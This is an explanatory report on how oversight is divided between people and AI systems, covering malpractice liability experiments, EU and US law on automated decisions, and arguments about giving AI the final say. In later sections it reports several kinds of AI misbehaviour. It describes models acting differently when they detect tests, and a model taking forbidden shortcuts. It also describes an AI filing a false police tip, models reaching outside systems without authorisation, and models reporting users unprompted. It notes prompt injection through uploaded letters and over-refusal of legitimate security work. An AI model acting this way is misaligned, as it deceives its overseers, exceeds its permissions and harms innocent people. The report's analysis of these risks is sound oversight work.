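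When the radiologist reads the scan also affects how people judge them. Bernstein's team gave 282 people the brain-bleed case again, and this time the AI always flagged the scan. Nearly 75% found that a radiologist who read the scan only once, after the AI's alert, had failed in their duty of care. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had also read it before the alert, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether a double reading would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality.

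Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's output takes longer, but it also reduces automation bias, so this is a rare case in which the legally safer routine is probably better for patients.

### When the advice itself is unusual

A second group of experiments tested whether doctors are safer from liability when they follow an AI or normal practice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited 2,000 American adults in March 2020. Each read about a patient with ovarian cancer whose doctor had received an AI system's advice on a drug dose. The system recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every scenario. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

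Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024. They included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints, rather than on juries. The table rearranges the average ratings by the dose the patient received. (The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, evidently a misprint.)

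| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

Americans rated a doctor who disagreed with the AI lower than one who gave the same treatment in agreement with it, by 1.22 points in 2020 and 0.42 points in 2023, whichever dose the doctor chose. The penalty may have shrunk as people became more familiar with AI's mistakes, but this is only a guess because the two surveys recruited different people.

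German doctors were more lenient overall. They rated a colleague lower for giving an unusual dose against the AI's advice. They also gave a lower rating for giving the standard dose against its advice, but that difference could be due to chance. A doctor who follows normal practice may therefore have less to fear from a court that relies on experts.

In all these experiments, people judged a short written case without hearing opposing experts or debating with other jurors. In the dosing studies, the advice also came before the decision, not as an objection to a decision already made. Most malpractice claims settle before trial, though lawyers negotiate with the likely verdict in mind.

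### Does fear of blame make people comply?

The precision rule shows how liability could distort decisions. Suppose missing a bleed is ten times as bad for patients as an unnecessary scan. Acting on an alert is worthwhile if the alert has more than a 1 in 11 chance of being right. A radiologist who expects an overridden alert to be used against them in court may feel that a missed bleed is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary scan. They would act on any alert with more than a 1 in 101 chance of being right, and many more patients would have unnecessary scans.

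Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, says that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients face extra tests and anxiety as a result. But legal fear can also lead doctors to disregard AI. For *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, Mansi and Riedl (2025) interviewed ten American physicians about a hypothetical AI system that recommended drug doses. Most said they would disregard it if it disagreed with them, because following it might expose them to more liability. One worried about how a lawyer might use a record of each recommendation they had accepted or rejected.

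The mock-juror results suggest that these physicians may have misjudged the risk. Mansi and Riedl cite research showing that doctors often misunderstand their legal risk and change how they practise anyway. Doctors still override most drug interaction alerts, so fear that the log could be used in court does not make them accept every alert. That fear may have more effect on rare, serious alerts, where a lawsuit is easier to imagine. No study here measured whether doctors accept more alerts when they know a court could see the log.

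### Cases that reached a court or a disciplinary board

Tacconelli and colleagues say there have been too few real negligence cases involving medical AI to study. The best-known override case to end in court involves a much simpler machine, an electronic medicine cabinet. In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, could not find a sedative called Versed in the cabinet for a patient. She used the cabinet's override function and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. She gave it to the patient, who died.

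Tennessee's nursing board at first took no action against Vaught, but it revoked her licence in 2021. In 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and the judge sentenced her to three years' probation. Prosecutors stressed the warnings she had missed, including one on the vial's cap. Vaught admitted her mistake but said that nurses at the hospital used overrides every day. The hospital settled with the patient's family and did not face criminal charges.

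Besides the override, she made the mistake of not reading the label. But if overrides were as common as she said, the hospital had let its check become a formality. A criminal trial of one nurse was a poor way to examine the hospital's role.

### The nearest person takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system becomes a "moral crumple zone" when it fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the company behind it, even if they had little control over what happened. One of her examples is the Air France crash of 2009, in which ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the crew suddenly had to deal with an emergency. People are bad at taking over at the last minute, so they are likely to fail when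 a design depends on it.

A later case fits her argument. In 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. EDPS notes that US accident investigators blamed the driver's distraction but also found that Uber had done too little to make sure she was paying attention. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and got three years' probation.

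Nguyen and colleagues tested how people reassign blame when they cannot assign it to an AI. They gave 199 American mock jurors cases in which generative AI had contributed to harm, such as one where an AI agent deleted business data. Participants divided the blame among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. Of those whose answers passed the researchers' checks, 36% assigned some blame to the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked participants to divide the blame again.

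One participant put 10% of the fault on the victim, 40% on the company, 35% on the user and 15% on the AI. Without the AI, the same person put 25% on the victim, 30% on the company and 45% on the user. The company's share fell, even though the 15% assigned to its product could have been added to it. In 73% of the cases where someone had blamed the AI, at least part of the AI's share went to the victim or the user. In most of these, people raised everyone's share roughly in proportion. In 27%, the victim or user got more than that would explain.

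None of the cases involved an overridden alert, and Elish was writing mainly about people who supervise machines. When a system oversees a person, the person makes the original decision, so they often have more control over the result and deserve more of the blame. But they usually have no control over how many false alarms they get, how long they have to respond or how many cases they must handle a day.

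The main reply to Elish, that people take more care when they have to answer for their mistakes, is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. If doctors could never be liable for ignoring an alert, some might stop reading alerts. But experiments have had mixed results on whether accountability reduces automation bias, and research cited by Mansi and Riedl finds that fear of malpractice claims makes healthcare more expensive without clearly making it better.

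The two arguments are easier to reconcile if each party is responsible for what it could control. The doctor should answer for whether they read the alert and had a sensible reason to override it. The hospital should answer for the alert's threshold, the workload and the time allowed, and the maker for defects and any error rates it hid. This gives the hospital a reason to fix a bad alert, which an individual doctor usually can't do.

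### European law on automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. It allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, where a law authorises it or where the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

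Software that suspends a worker may well be making a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, but an alert that the worker can ignore is not such a decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic and treated the closures as automated decisions. An employer therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by having someone approve the software's decision.

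The EU's AI Act puts stricter duties on "high-risk" AI, including many of the uses listed in its Annex III. The list includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour, or that helps decide on promotion or dismissal. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand, override and stop them. Article 26 requires employers to assign oversight to trained people with authority, tell workers before using the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

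Some overseeing systems may be exempt from these duties. Article 6 exempts software that only detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions and isn't meant to replace or influence a person's completed assessment without proper human review. The Act's own example is software that flags inconsistencies in a teacher's grading, so a tool that flags one odd exam mark may qualify. But the exemption never applies to software that profiles people, which includes automatically evaluating someone's performance at work. A tool that ranks teachers by reliability therefore probably won't qualify.

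These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The ban on AI that infers workers' emotions has applied since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. A call centre, for example, can't use software to judge from employees' voices whether they are angry. The Act does not count tiredness as an emotion, and it specifically mentions systems that detect fatigue in professional drivers and pilots, so a haulage company can use a camera to spot a sleepy driver.

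Annex III of the AI Act mentions neither driver monitoring nor trading surveillance. A camera that comes with a private car falls under vehicle rules, and most of the Act does not apply to it directly. But if a haulage company uses such a camera's alerts to rate its drivers, the entry on monitoring workers seems to apply. The same entry seems to cover a bank's surveillance of its own traders but not of its clients, though one program may monitor both. The entry makes no exception for monitoring that other laws require. This is an interpretation of the text, so a bank or haulage company should get legal advice before relying on it.

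### Protection for people who override

The EU's Platform Work Directive covers people who work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The worker can ask for an explanation and a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks.

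The directive also deals with defensive compliance. The people who oversee a platform's automated systems must have the authority to override them, and the platform can't dismiss or discipline them for doing that job. These rules would have helped the Polish advisers whose managers banned overrides. They don't protect couriers or drivers who ignore an alert about their own work. But a hospital or bank could adopt a similar rule that protects staff from discipline if they override a system in good faith and state a reason.

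### New rules in California and Colorado

On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed several laws on AI at work. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which sponsored some of them, lists three that bear on overseeing systems:

- SB 947 stops employers from disciplining or firing workers on the word of an AI system alone.
- AB 1883 bans AI surveillance that infers or predicts workers' emotional states.
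- AB 1979 requires a licensed health professional, not AI, to remain the decision-maker in clinical practice.

SB 947 requires a person to review and corroborate a decision if an automated system was the main basis for it. Workers have a right to know that the employer used AI and can ask for the data behind the decision, according to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). The corroboration requirement is its most useful part, because a manager who only rereads the software's report has not checked whether it is right.

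Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, gives an example of what workers object to. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at the healthcare company Kaiser Permanente, said that because her voice is hoarse, she had struggled with software that scored her empathy. Governor Newsom vetoed two other AI bills that unions wanted for health workers.

In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a lighter one that drops the duty of care and the required impact assessments, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026). The new law covers employees and job applicants. According to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026), it relies on notice before an automated tool is used, disclosure after an unfavourable decision, record-keeping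 and human review. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reported in May that the law is due to start on 1 January 2027, though a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it.

Nguyen and colleagues report that Colorado's law also divides fault between an automated tool's developer and the organisation that used it, according to how much each contributed, if the tool materially influences a decision that breaks the state's discrimination law.

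### What to record and how to appeal

A log that records only the alert and the override is unfair to the person, because it leaves out everything that might justify their decision. A fuller log also lets a court or an employer examine the organisation's own choices.

| What to record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| The data the system had, and what was missing | Whether the person knew something the system did not |
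| The person's judgment before the alert | Whether they examined the case themselves |
| The exact alert and when it appeared | Whether they had time to act on it |
| Their response and a short reason | Whether they considered the alert or dismissed it by habit |
| The software version and threshold, who set the threshold and on what evidence | Whether the organisation or the maker shares the blame |
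| How often that type of alert had recently been right | How seriously a careful person would have taken it |

The last row matters because mock jurors judged radiologists less harshly when they knew the AI's error rates. An organisation should calculate these rates from its override audits before any lawsuit, since rates calculated afterwards will look self-serving.

Six months is too short to keep these records if someone might sue. In England, for example, an injured patient normally has three years to start a claim. A detailed log also exposes staff to more surveillance, and if they expect every reason they give to end up in a disciplinary file, they will write whatever sounds safest. The organisation should therefore limit who can read the log and decide beforehand when managers may use it for discipline.

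Some appeals need an immediate answer, and others need a slower review. A doctor whose prescription the software has blocked needs a colleague who can release it within minutes. A driver whom the software has suspended, or a patient whom it has refused treatment, needs a slower review by someone who took no part in the original decision. That reviewer must be able to see the evidence, hear the person's side and change the result. The EDPS adds that reviewers need enough time and must not fear consequences from their employer for overruling the system. When an appeal shows that an alert was wrong, the reviewer should correct the person's record and report the mistake to whoever sets the alert threshold.

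## Dividing oversight between people and AI as systems improve

In most hospitals, doctors make the decisions, software sometimes flags possible errors, and the doctors have the final say. This works well as long as the doctors are right in most disagreements. As AI systems improve, the software will be right more often, and hospitals will have to reconsider whether doctors should have the final say.

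### Five ways to divide the work

| Arrangement | Who settles a disagreement | What it needs | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides, AI checks | The person | People who can tell right alerts from false alarms | People dismiss correct alerts |
| AI decides, person checks | The person, if they notice a problem | Time and skill to examine the case | People approve without looking |
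| Both judge separately | A third person or a panel | An arbitrator who knows more than either, or has more time | The arbitrator rejects the better answer |
| Each case goes to whichever is better | Nobody, since only one of them judges it | A way to tell beforehand who is better | Unusual cases go to the wrong one |
| AI decides, people can appeal | A human reviewer | People who know about the decision and can contest it | Nobody contests a mistake |

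When AI decides and a person checks, the person often has too many cases to examine properly. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had a better experience when they looked for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrated on borderline marks. The study was qualitative, so it can't show which approach catches more errors. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) adds that people may also interfere in tasks the AI already does better, or fail to step in when the AI meets an unfamiliar case.

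Having the person and the AI judge each case separately guards against automation bias, because the person never sees the AI's answer, but the work must be done twice. The result also depends on the arbitrator. In the NHS breast-screening study described earlier, arbitration removed most of the software's advantage in finding cancers early.

Sending each case to either a person or an AI, whichever is better at it, worked well in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. This saves work, but it also means that neither checks the other's decisions.

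Appeals direct human effort to cases where somebody objects, so they miss mistakes that nobody has a reason to contest. A taxpayer will appeal a bill that is too high but not a refund that is too large, and a patient whom software wrongly clears of cancer doesn't know there is anything to appeal.

### How well people and AI do together

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone.

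*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) breaks down the second result. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat the people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example from the meta-analysis in which people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time.

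Those experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, and most of the systems were not generative AI. There was some reason to hope the loss would disappear. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone.

Newer experiments have not supported this. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse studies of people working with generative AI. The analysis covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the 2024 analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those experiments, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

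Results varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor forecast for any one workplace. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers hand-checked only 30 at each stage. Still, the conclusion is hard to dismiss because two analyses of almost entirely different studies both reached it.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This fits the case for dividing the work, but the experiments that divided it may have differed in other ways too.

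Nearly all of this evidence concerns systems weaker than those of late 2026. *AutoAnalysis* included only peer-reviewed papers, which usually appear long after the experiment. Much of the field evidence concerns even older technology, since Penda's tool ran on GPT-4o and many hospital alerts apply fixed rules. Current systems should be right more often when they disagree with people, but people may not respond to them any better. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read applications less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

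### The argument for giving AI the final say

Suppose a doctor and an AI system disagree on 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, and the system is right in 800 of them. If the system has the final say, 200 errors remain. Now suppose the doctor has the final say, and accepts the system's answer in 60% of the cases where it is right and 20% of those where it is wrong. The table shows how many errors remain, and how that number changes if the system improves but the doctor accepts its answers at the same rates.

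| | System right in 800 | System right in 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct objections the doctor rejects | 320 | 380 |
| Wrong objections the doctor accepts | 40 | 10 |
| Errors if the doctor has the final say | 360 | 390 |
| Errors if the system has the final say | 200 | 50 |

The doctor makes more errors in total as the system improves, because the system raises more correct objections and the doctor still rejects two in five of them. The number of extra errors from leaving the final say with the doctor rises from 160 to 340.

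Let q be the share of disagreements in which the system is right, which for a checking system is its precision. As before, r is the share of correct alerts the person accepts and g the share of false alarms they accept. The system should have the final say if:

q > (1 − g) / ((1 − g) + (1 − r))

With r at 60% and g at 20%, the threshold is two thirds. To do better than a system that is right in 95% of disagreements, a doctor who accepts 20% of false alarms would have to accept almost 96% of correct alerts. No group of professionals in the studies described earlier came close to that rate.

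The argument is strong if all errors can be counted and do equal harm, the doctor knows nothing the system doesn't, the doctor's judgment of alerts stays the same, and the system's failures are independent, honest mistakes.

### Counting errors and weighing them

The decision to give a system the final say should rest on its accuracy when it disagrees with the person, which can be far lower than its overall accuracy. The system in the earlier 10,000-decision example was right in 89.5% of all decisions but in only 30% of disagreements. A vendor's figure for overall accuracy is therefore not enough to justify giving a system the final say.

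For some decisions, such as whether to grant bail, nobody can measure even that, because the right answer often never becomes known. A panel of experts can judge the disagreements instead, but the experts may make the same mistakes as the person or the system.

The conclusion can change if one kind of mistake is more harmful than the other. When the system is right in 800 cases, the doctor should keep the final say if wrongly reversing a sound decision is more than twice as harmful as leaving an error in place. When the system is right in 950, the wrong reversal has to be more than 9.5 times as harmful. Cancelling an operation that a patient urgently needs might be that harmful, but ordering an unnecessary blood test would not.

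### What the person knows and how they respond

An average can also hide a group of cases in which the person has better information. Suppose that in 150 of the 1,000 disagreements, the doctor noticed something during an examination that was not recorded, and the doctor is right in 120 of them. The system is right in 770 of the other 850. If the doctor decides the 150 cases and the system decides the rest, there are 110 errors, compared with 200 if the system decides them all.

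This only works if the hospital can identify the 150 cases. Doctors could state what they know that the system doesn't, but some would soon learn to claim such knowledge every time. Auditors could check a sample of these statements and withdraw the exception for types of cases where it doesn't help.

A doctor who learns that the system is right 95% of the time will presumably also yield to it more often. If the doctor accepts 90% of its correct objections and 70% of its wrong ones, 130 errors remain, far fewer than 390 but more than the 50 that would remain if the system decided alone. More trust brings the doctor's results closer to the system's, but to do better than the system, the doctor must get better at telling its correct objections from its wrong ones.

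Discernment can improve or get worse. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians scored higher when they were shown a rating of how reliable each piece of AI advice was. Among the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study, discernment may have got worse. An organisation should therefore measure r and g again after each major upgrade.

### Failures that thousands of sites share

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each face the same kind of difficult case on the same day. If doctors decide, and each has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, about 200 will be wrong, usually between 175 and 225. If every hospital uses the same AI system, and there is a 5% chance that it mishandles this kind of case, the average is 50 errors, but the actual number will be either 0 or 1,000.

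The system is better on average, but 1,000 simultaneous errors may do more than 1,000 times the harm of one. They could use up the supply of a drug or fill every intensive care unit. However, 1,000 identical errors are easier to notice than 200 scattered ones, and a single update can fix them. The danger is greatest when harm takes years to appear, as with a missed cancer, because the fault could affect years of decisions before anyone notices it.

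People also have more to gain from manipulating a shared system, because a trick that gets a false insurance claim past a widely used AI system works wherever that system is used, not just on one clerk. Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text the model reads contains hidden instructions. For example, a patient's uploaded letter could include an instruction to approve a claim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as or better than its predecessor on every prompt injection test in the card. This is progress, but it doesn't show how the model would hold up against someone who has months to find a weakness.

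### Models that recognise tests

An organisation that gives an AI system the final say relies on tests of the system's accuracy. Those tests are weaker evidence if the system behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

Anthropic used tools that read some of the internal states of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. In 43% of the transcripts from the model's behavioural audit, the readings suggested that it treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) writes that the model's system card gives little idea of how much its behaviour changed as a result.

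*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same model with stronger safeguards, took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of one task. When a line was added saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, the rates were 57% and 53%. The experiment took a few days and tested one unusual task, and peralice calls the result tentative. If it holds more widely, an auditor who announced the test would underestimate how often the model takes forbidden shortcuts by a factor of about five.

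In the example of the doctor, a system that was right in 95% of disagreements during testing should still have the final say if the true figure were 70%. Deliberate failures would be more worrying than a general decline, because a system could be right nearly all the time and still fail on purpose in the few cases that most affected its goals. Nobody has shown this in software that checks doctors or drivers, and there is little reason to expect it from a program that only scores mammograms. The concern applies mainly to oversight systems that use general-purpose models.

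Developers have become less confident. In its September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low rather than very low" because of incidents during cybersecurity tests.

### Reasons that accuracy does not settle

People may be entitled to a human decision even when a machine would make fewer mistakes. In the seminar report by Langer and colleagues, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg lists several aims of human oversight besides reducing risk, including accountability and people's autonomy. A defendant facing prison may reasonably want someone to listen, give reasons and answer for the decision. But a defendant wrongly detained by a judge who is less accurate than the machine also has a reasonable complaint. The decision-maker's legitimacy matters most when a decision judges a person and can take away their freedom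 or livelihood, and hardly at all when a car brakes to avoid a wall.

An appeal to a person can meet part of this demand. Suppose the system is right in 800 of the 1,000 disagreements and has the final say, but doctors can appeal. They appeal in 120 of the 200 cases where it is wrong and 80 of the 800 where it is right. A reviewer corrects 90 of the system's errors and wrongly reverses 8 correct decisions. Appeals therefore reduce the errors from 200 to 118, and the reviewer examines only 200 cases. If the system is right in 950 disagreements and the rates of appeal, correction and wrongful reversal stay the same, appeals reduce the errors from 50 to about 37. Appeals prevent fewer errors as the system improves, so the case for them depends more on legitimacy.

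Appeals need reviewers who can still do the work themselves. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that human oversight weakens as AI improves, because AI takes over the practice that keeps people competent. The evidence of lost skill in colonoscopy is mixed, so the article overstates its case in claiming that this is already happening everywhere. But when the system always has the final say, doctors have less reason to think hard about their decisions, and new doctors may never learn to. No one has studied such an arrangement for long enough to know whether doctors' skills suffer.

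The last objection is that human discretion, though it causes many errors, makes bad orders harder to carry out. If doctors have the final say, a health insurer that wants to refuse expensive treatments has to persuade or pressure thousands of them, and some will refuse or complain in public. If an AI system has the final say, the insurer may need only to change the system's instructions. The same is true of a government that wants its officials to treat one group more harshly.

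More accurate AI does not weaken this objection, since a more capable system would carry out a bad instruction more reliably. Outside supervision can help, though regulators may depend on the companies they regulate. The World Economic Forum article notes that the EU's AI Office has to draw much of its expertise from those companies.

### Models that refuse or report without being asked

General-purpose models already oversee their users in a limited way by refusing some requests. A refusal blocks the user, so it involves the same trade-off between missed harm and false alarms as any alert threshold. In tests without its usual safeguards, Claude Opus 5.5 helped with harmless and ambiguous security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it refused malicious requests least often. According to Anthropic's card, the company chose a temporarily wider safety margin for the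 separate software that screens requests while it works on reducing false alarms. A security researcher with a legitimate task may therefore be blocked because of a threshold that Anthropic chose.

Reporting a user is a more serious step than refusing a request, because it can bring in the police and is hard to undo. In 2025, VentureBeat reported a backlash from software developers after Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4 might contact the authorities or the press about a user it judged to be doing something seriously wrong. The behaviour had appeared in tests that gave the model unusual freedom to act. In a passage quoted by BGR, Anthropic warned that such reports could be mistaken if users gave the model incomplete or misleading information.

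False reports would probably outnumber correct ones. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 reveals a serious crime, and a model reports 90% of these and wrongly reports one in 10,000 of the rest. Only about one report in 12 would be correct. A similar objection in an O'Reilly article is that false alarms would harm people who are merely curious or unconventional.

A later incident shows that a model can send a false report without suspecting anyone. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out tasks on random web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it filled in the police tip form and claimed to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to create accounts or enter personal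 data, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

The police system marked the tip as spam, so no one investigated it. Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* that models also filed visa forms during tests. An organisation should therefore use technical permissions to control outside reporting, since written instructions may leave a gap.

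The company behind a model can also report users. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) writes that Anthropic referred two conversations to the police within six weeks, one from a user who had allegedly threatened its chief executive. Calling the police about a threat may well be right, but Brinsa objects that Anthropic has published no threshold for doing so. Users can't judge whether a company applies a rule fairly without knowing the rule.

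Trading surveillance is a better model, because the law sets what firms must report and a person decides what goes to the regulator. If the person who receives the alerts might be involved in the misconduct, the organisation can name a second recipient beforehand, such as its audit committee.

### Whose orders should the system follow?

An operator could misuse an overseeing system by instructing it to ignore certain activity, as when a bank has its surveillance software drop every alert about its most profitable trader. A human compliance officer can refuse such an instruction, which software usually can't do.

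O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2025 that AI agents should refuse illegal acts even when those acts would benefit the people they work for. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), the proposal builds on the law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others. That law assumes that agents have their own duty to obey the law, so that employers can't profit from harm by having someone else cause it. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) similarly argues that an AI agent should be loyal to the person it acts for unless doing so would break the law. It warns that a developer's own idea of harmful behaviour can interfere with that loyalty.

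*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) gives a further reason to design AI agents that treat the law as binding. Threats of punishment may not deter an AI whose motives differ from a person's, and people may be unable to disable an AI more capable than they are.

A system that followed the law would refuse the bank's order, because the bank has a legal duty to watch its traders. It would help less where the law is unclear, or where legality depends on facts outside the record. Many harmful choices are also legal. A hospital that saves staff time by setting an alert threshold too high has probably broken no law. In a country with unjust laws, a system that enforced them perfectly could be worse than officials who sometimes chose not to enforce them.

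Microsoft published its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on 14 September 2026. The code's single overriding objective is for people to keep meaningful control over AI, according to Woollacott's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that the company's models must never resist correction or shutdown, and that any breach of the code counts as a failure. IT-Online's *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (2026) adds that models may not expand their own goals, and that neither users nor operators can override the code's red lines, such as its ban on helping with cyberattacks. Microsoft has not yet trained models on the draft, but plans to use a revised version from 2027.

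The code doesn't settle who should have the final say over a prescription. A hospital could let software overrule its doctors and still be able to correct the software or shut it down, which would seem to satisfy the code. The case for keeping control over the system is much stronger than the case for keeping control over individual decisions. An organisation that gives up the final say on a type of decision can take it back if the results are bad, but only if the system doesn't resist being switched off.

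Human control in this sense means control by whoever has authority over the system, so it does not protect against a hospital or government that misuses the system. Requiring the system to follow the law would give some protection. This requirement is compatible with human control as long as the system's only response to an illegal order is to refuse it. If the system resisted shutdown because it judged the shutdown order illegal, it would be enforcing its own reading of the law, and nobody could correct it if that reading was wrong.

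### How to check the overseer

Before an organisation gives a system more power, it should run the proposed arrangement in shadow mode and have auditors judge the disagreements blind. If they review 400 disagreements and find the system right in 80%, the margin of error is about four percentage points. That is precise enough to compare the result with the threshold for giving the system the final say, provided the organisation has also measured how people respond to alerts.

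Estimating the risk of rare disasters takes far more cases, because a system that makes no catastrophic error in 3,000 cases could still make one in every 1,000. The organisation should therefore transfer power for one type of decision at a time, starting with decisions that are easy to reverse. It should run shadow mode again when the developer replaces the model, since the old results describe a different system. Shadow mode also uses real cases, which give a model fewer clues that it is being tested than artificial cases do.

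Auditors also have to check cases without an alert, where the person and the system may have made the same mistake. In the 10,000-decision example, a random sample of 500 such cases would contain about six errors. They can find more by sampling heavily from the kinds of cases where mistakes do the most harm.

Anthropic's experience shows why a lack of reported problems is weak evidence that none occurred. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, found in a review of past transcripts, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A later search covered 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. All the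 incidents found in the later search came from tests built by one outside partner, so a sample without that partner's tests would have missed them all.

This audit, like an audit of overrides, needs outcome data from outside the system, such as later cancer diagnoses. A second AI system can help search for mistakes, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that models from different families may make similar errors. Some auditors should work for someone other than the vendor or the manager who bought the system.

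Finally, the organisation needs a way to take back the final say. It should write down in advance what would trigger this, such as precision below the threshold for two months or a single error of a specified severity, and name a person who can act on it without the vendor's consent. Staff need regular practice without the system, as pilots do without the autopilot. If a hospital dismisses all its second readers, it can't bring them back in a week. It should therefore keep enough of them to run the service more slowly while it repairs the software, and test once or twice a year that they can do this.
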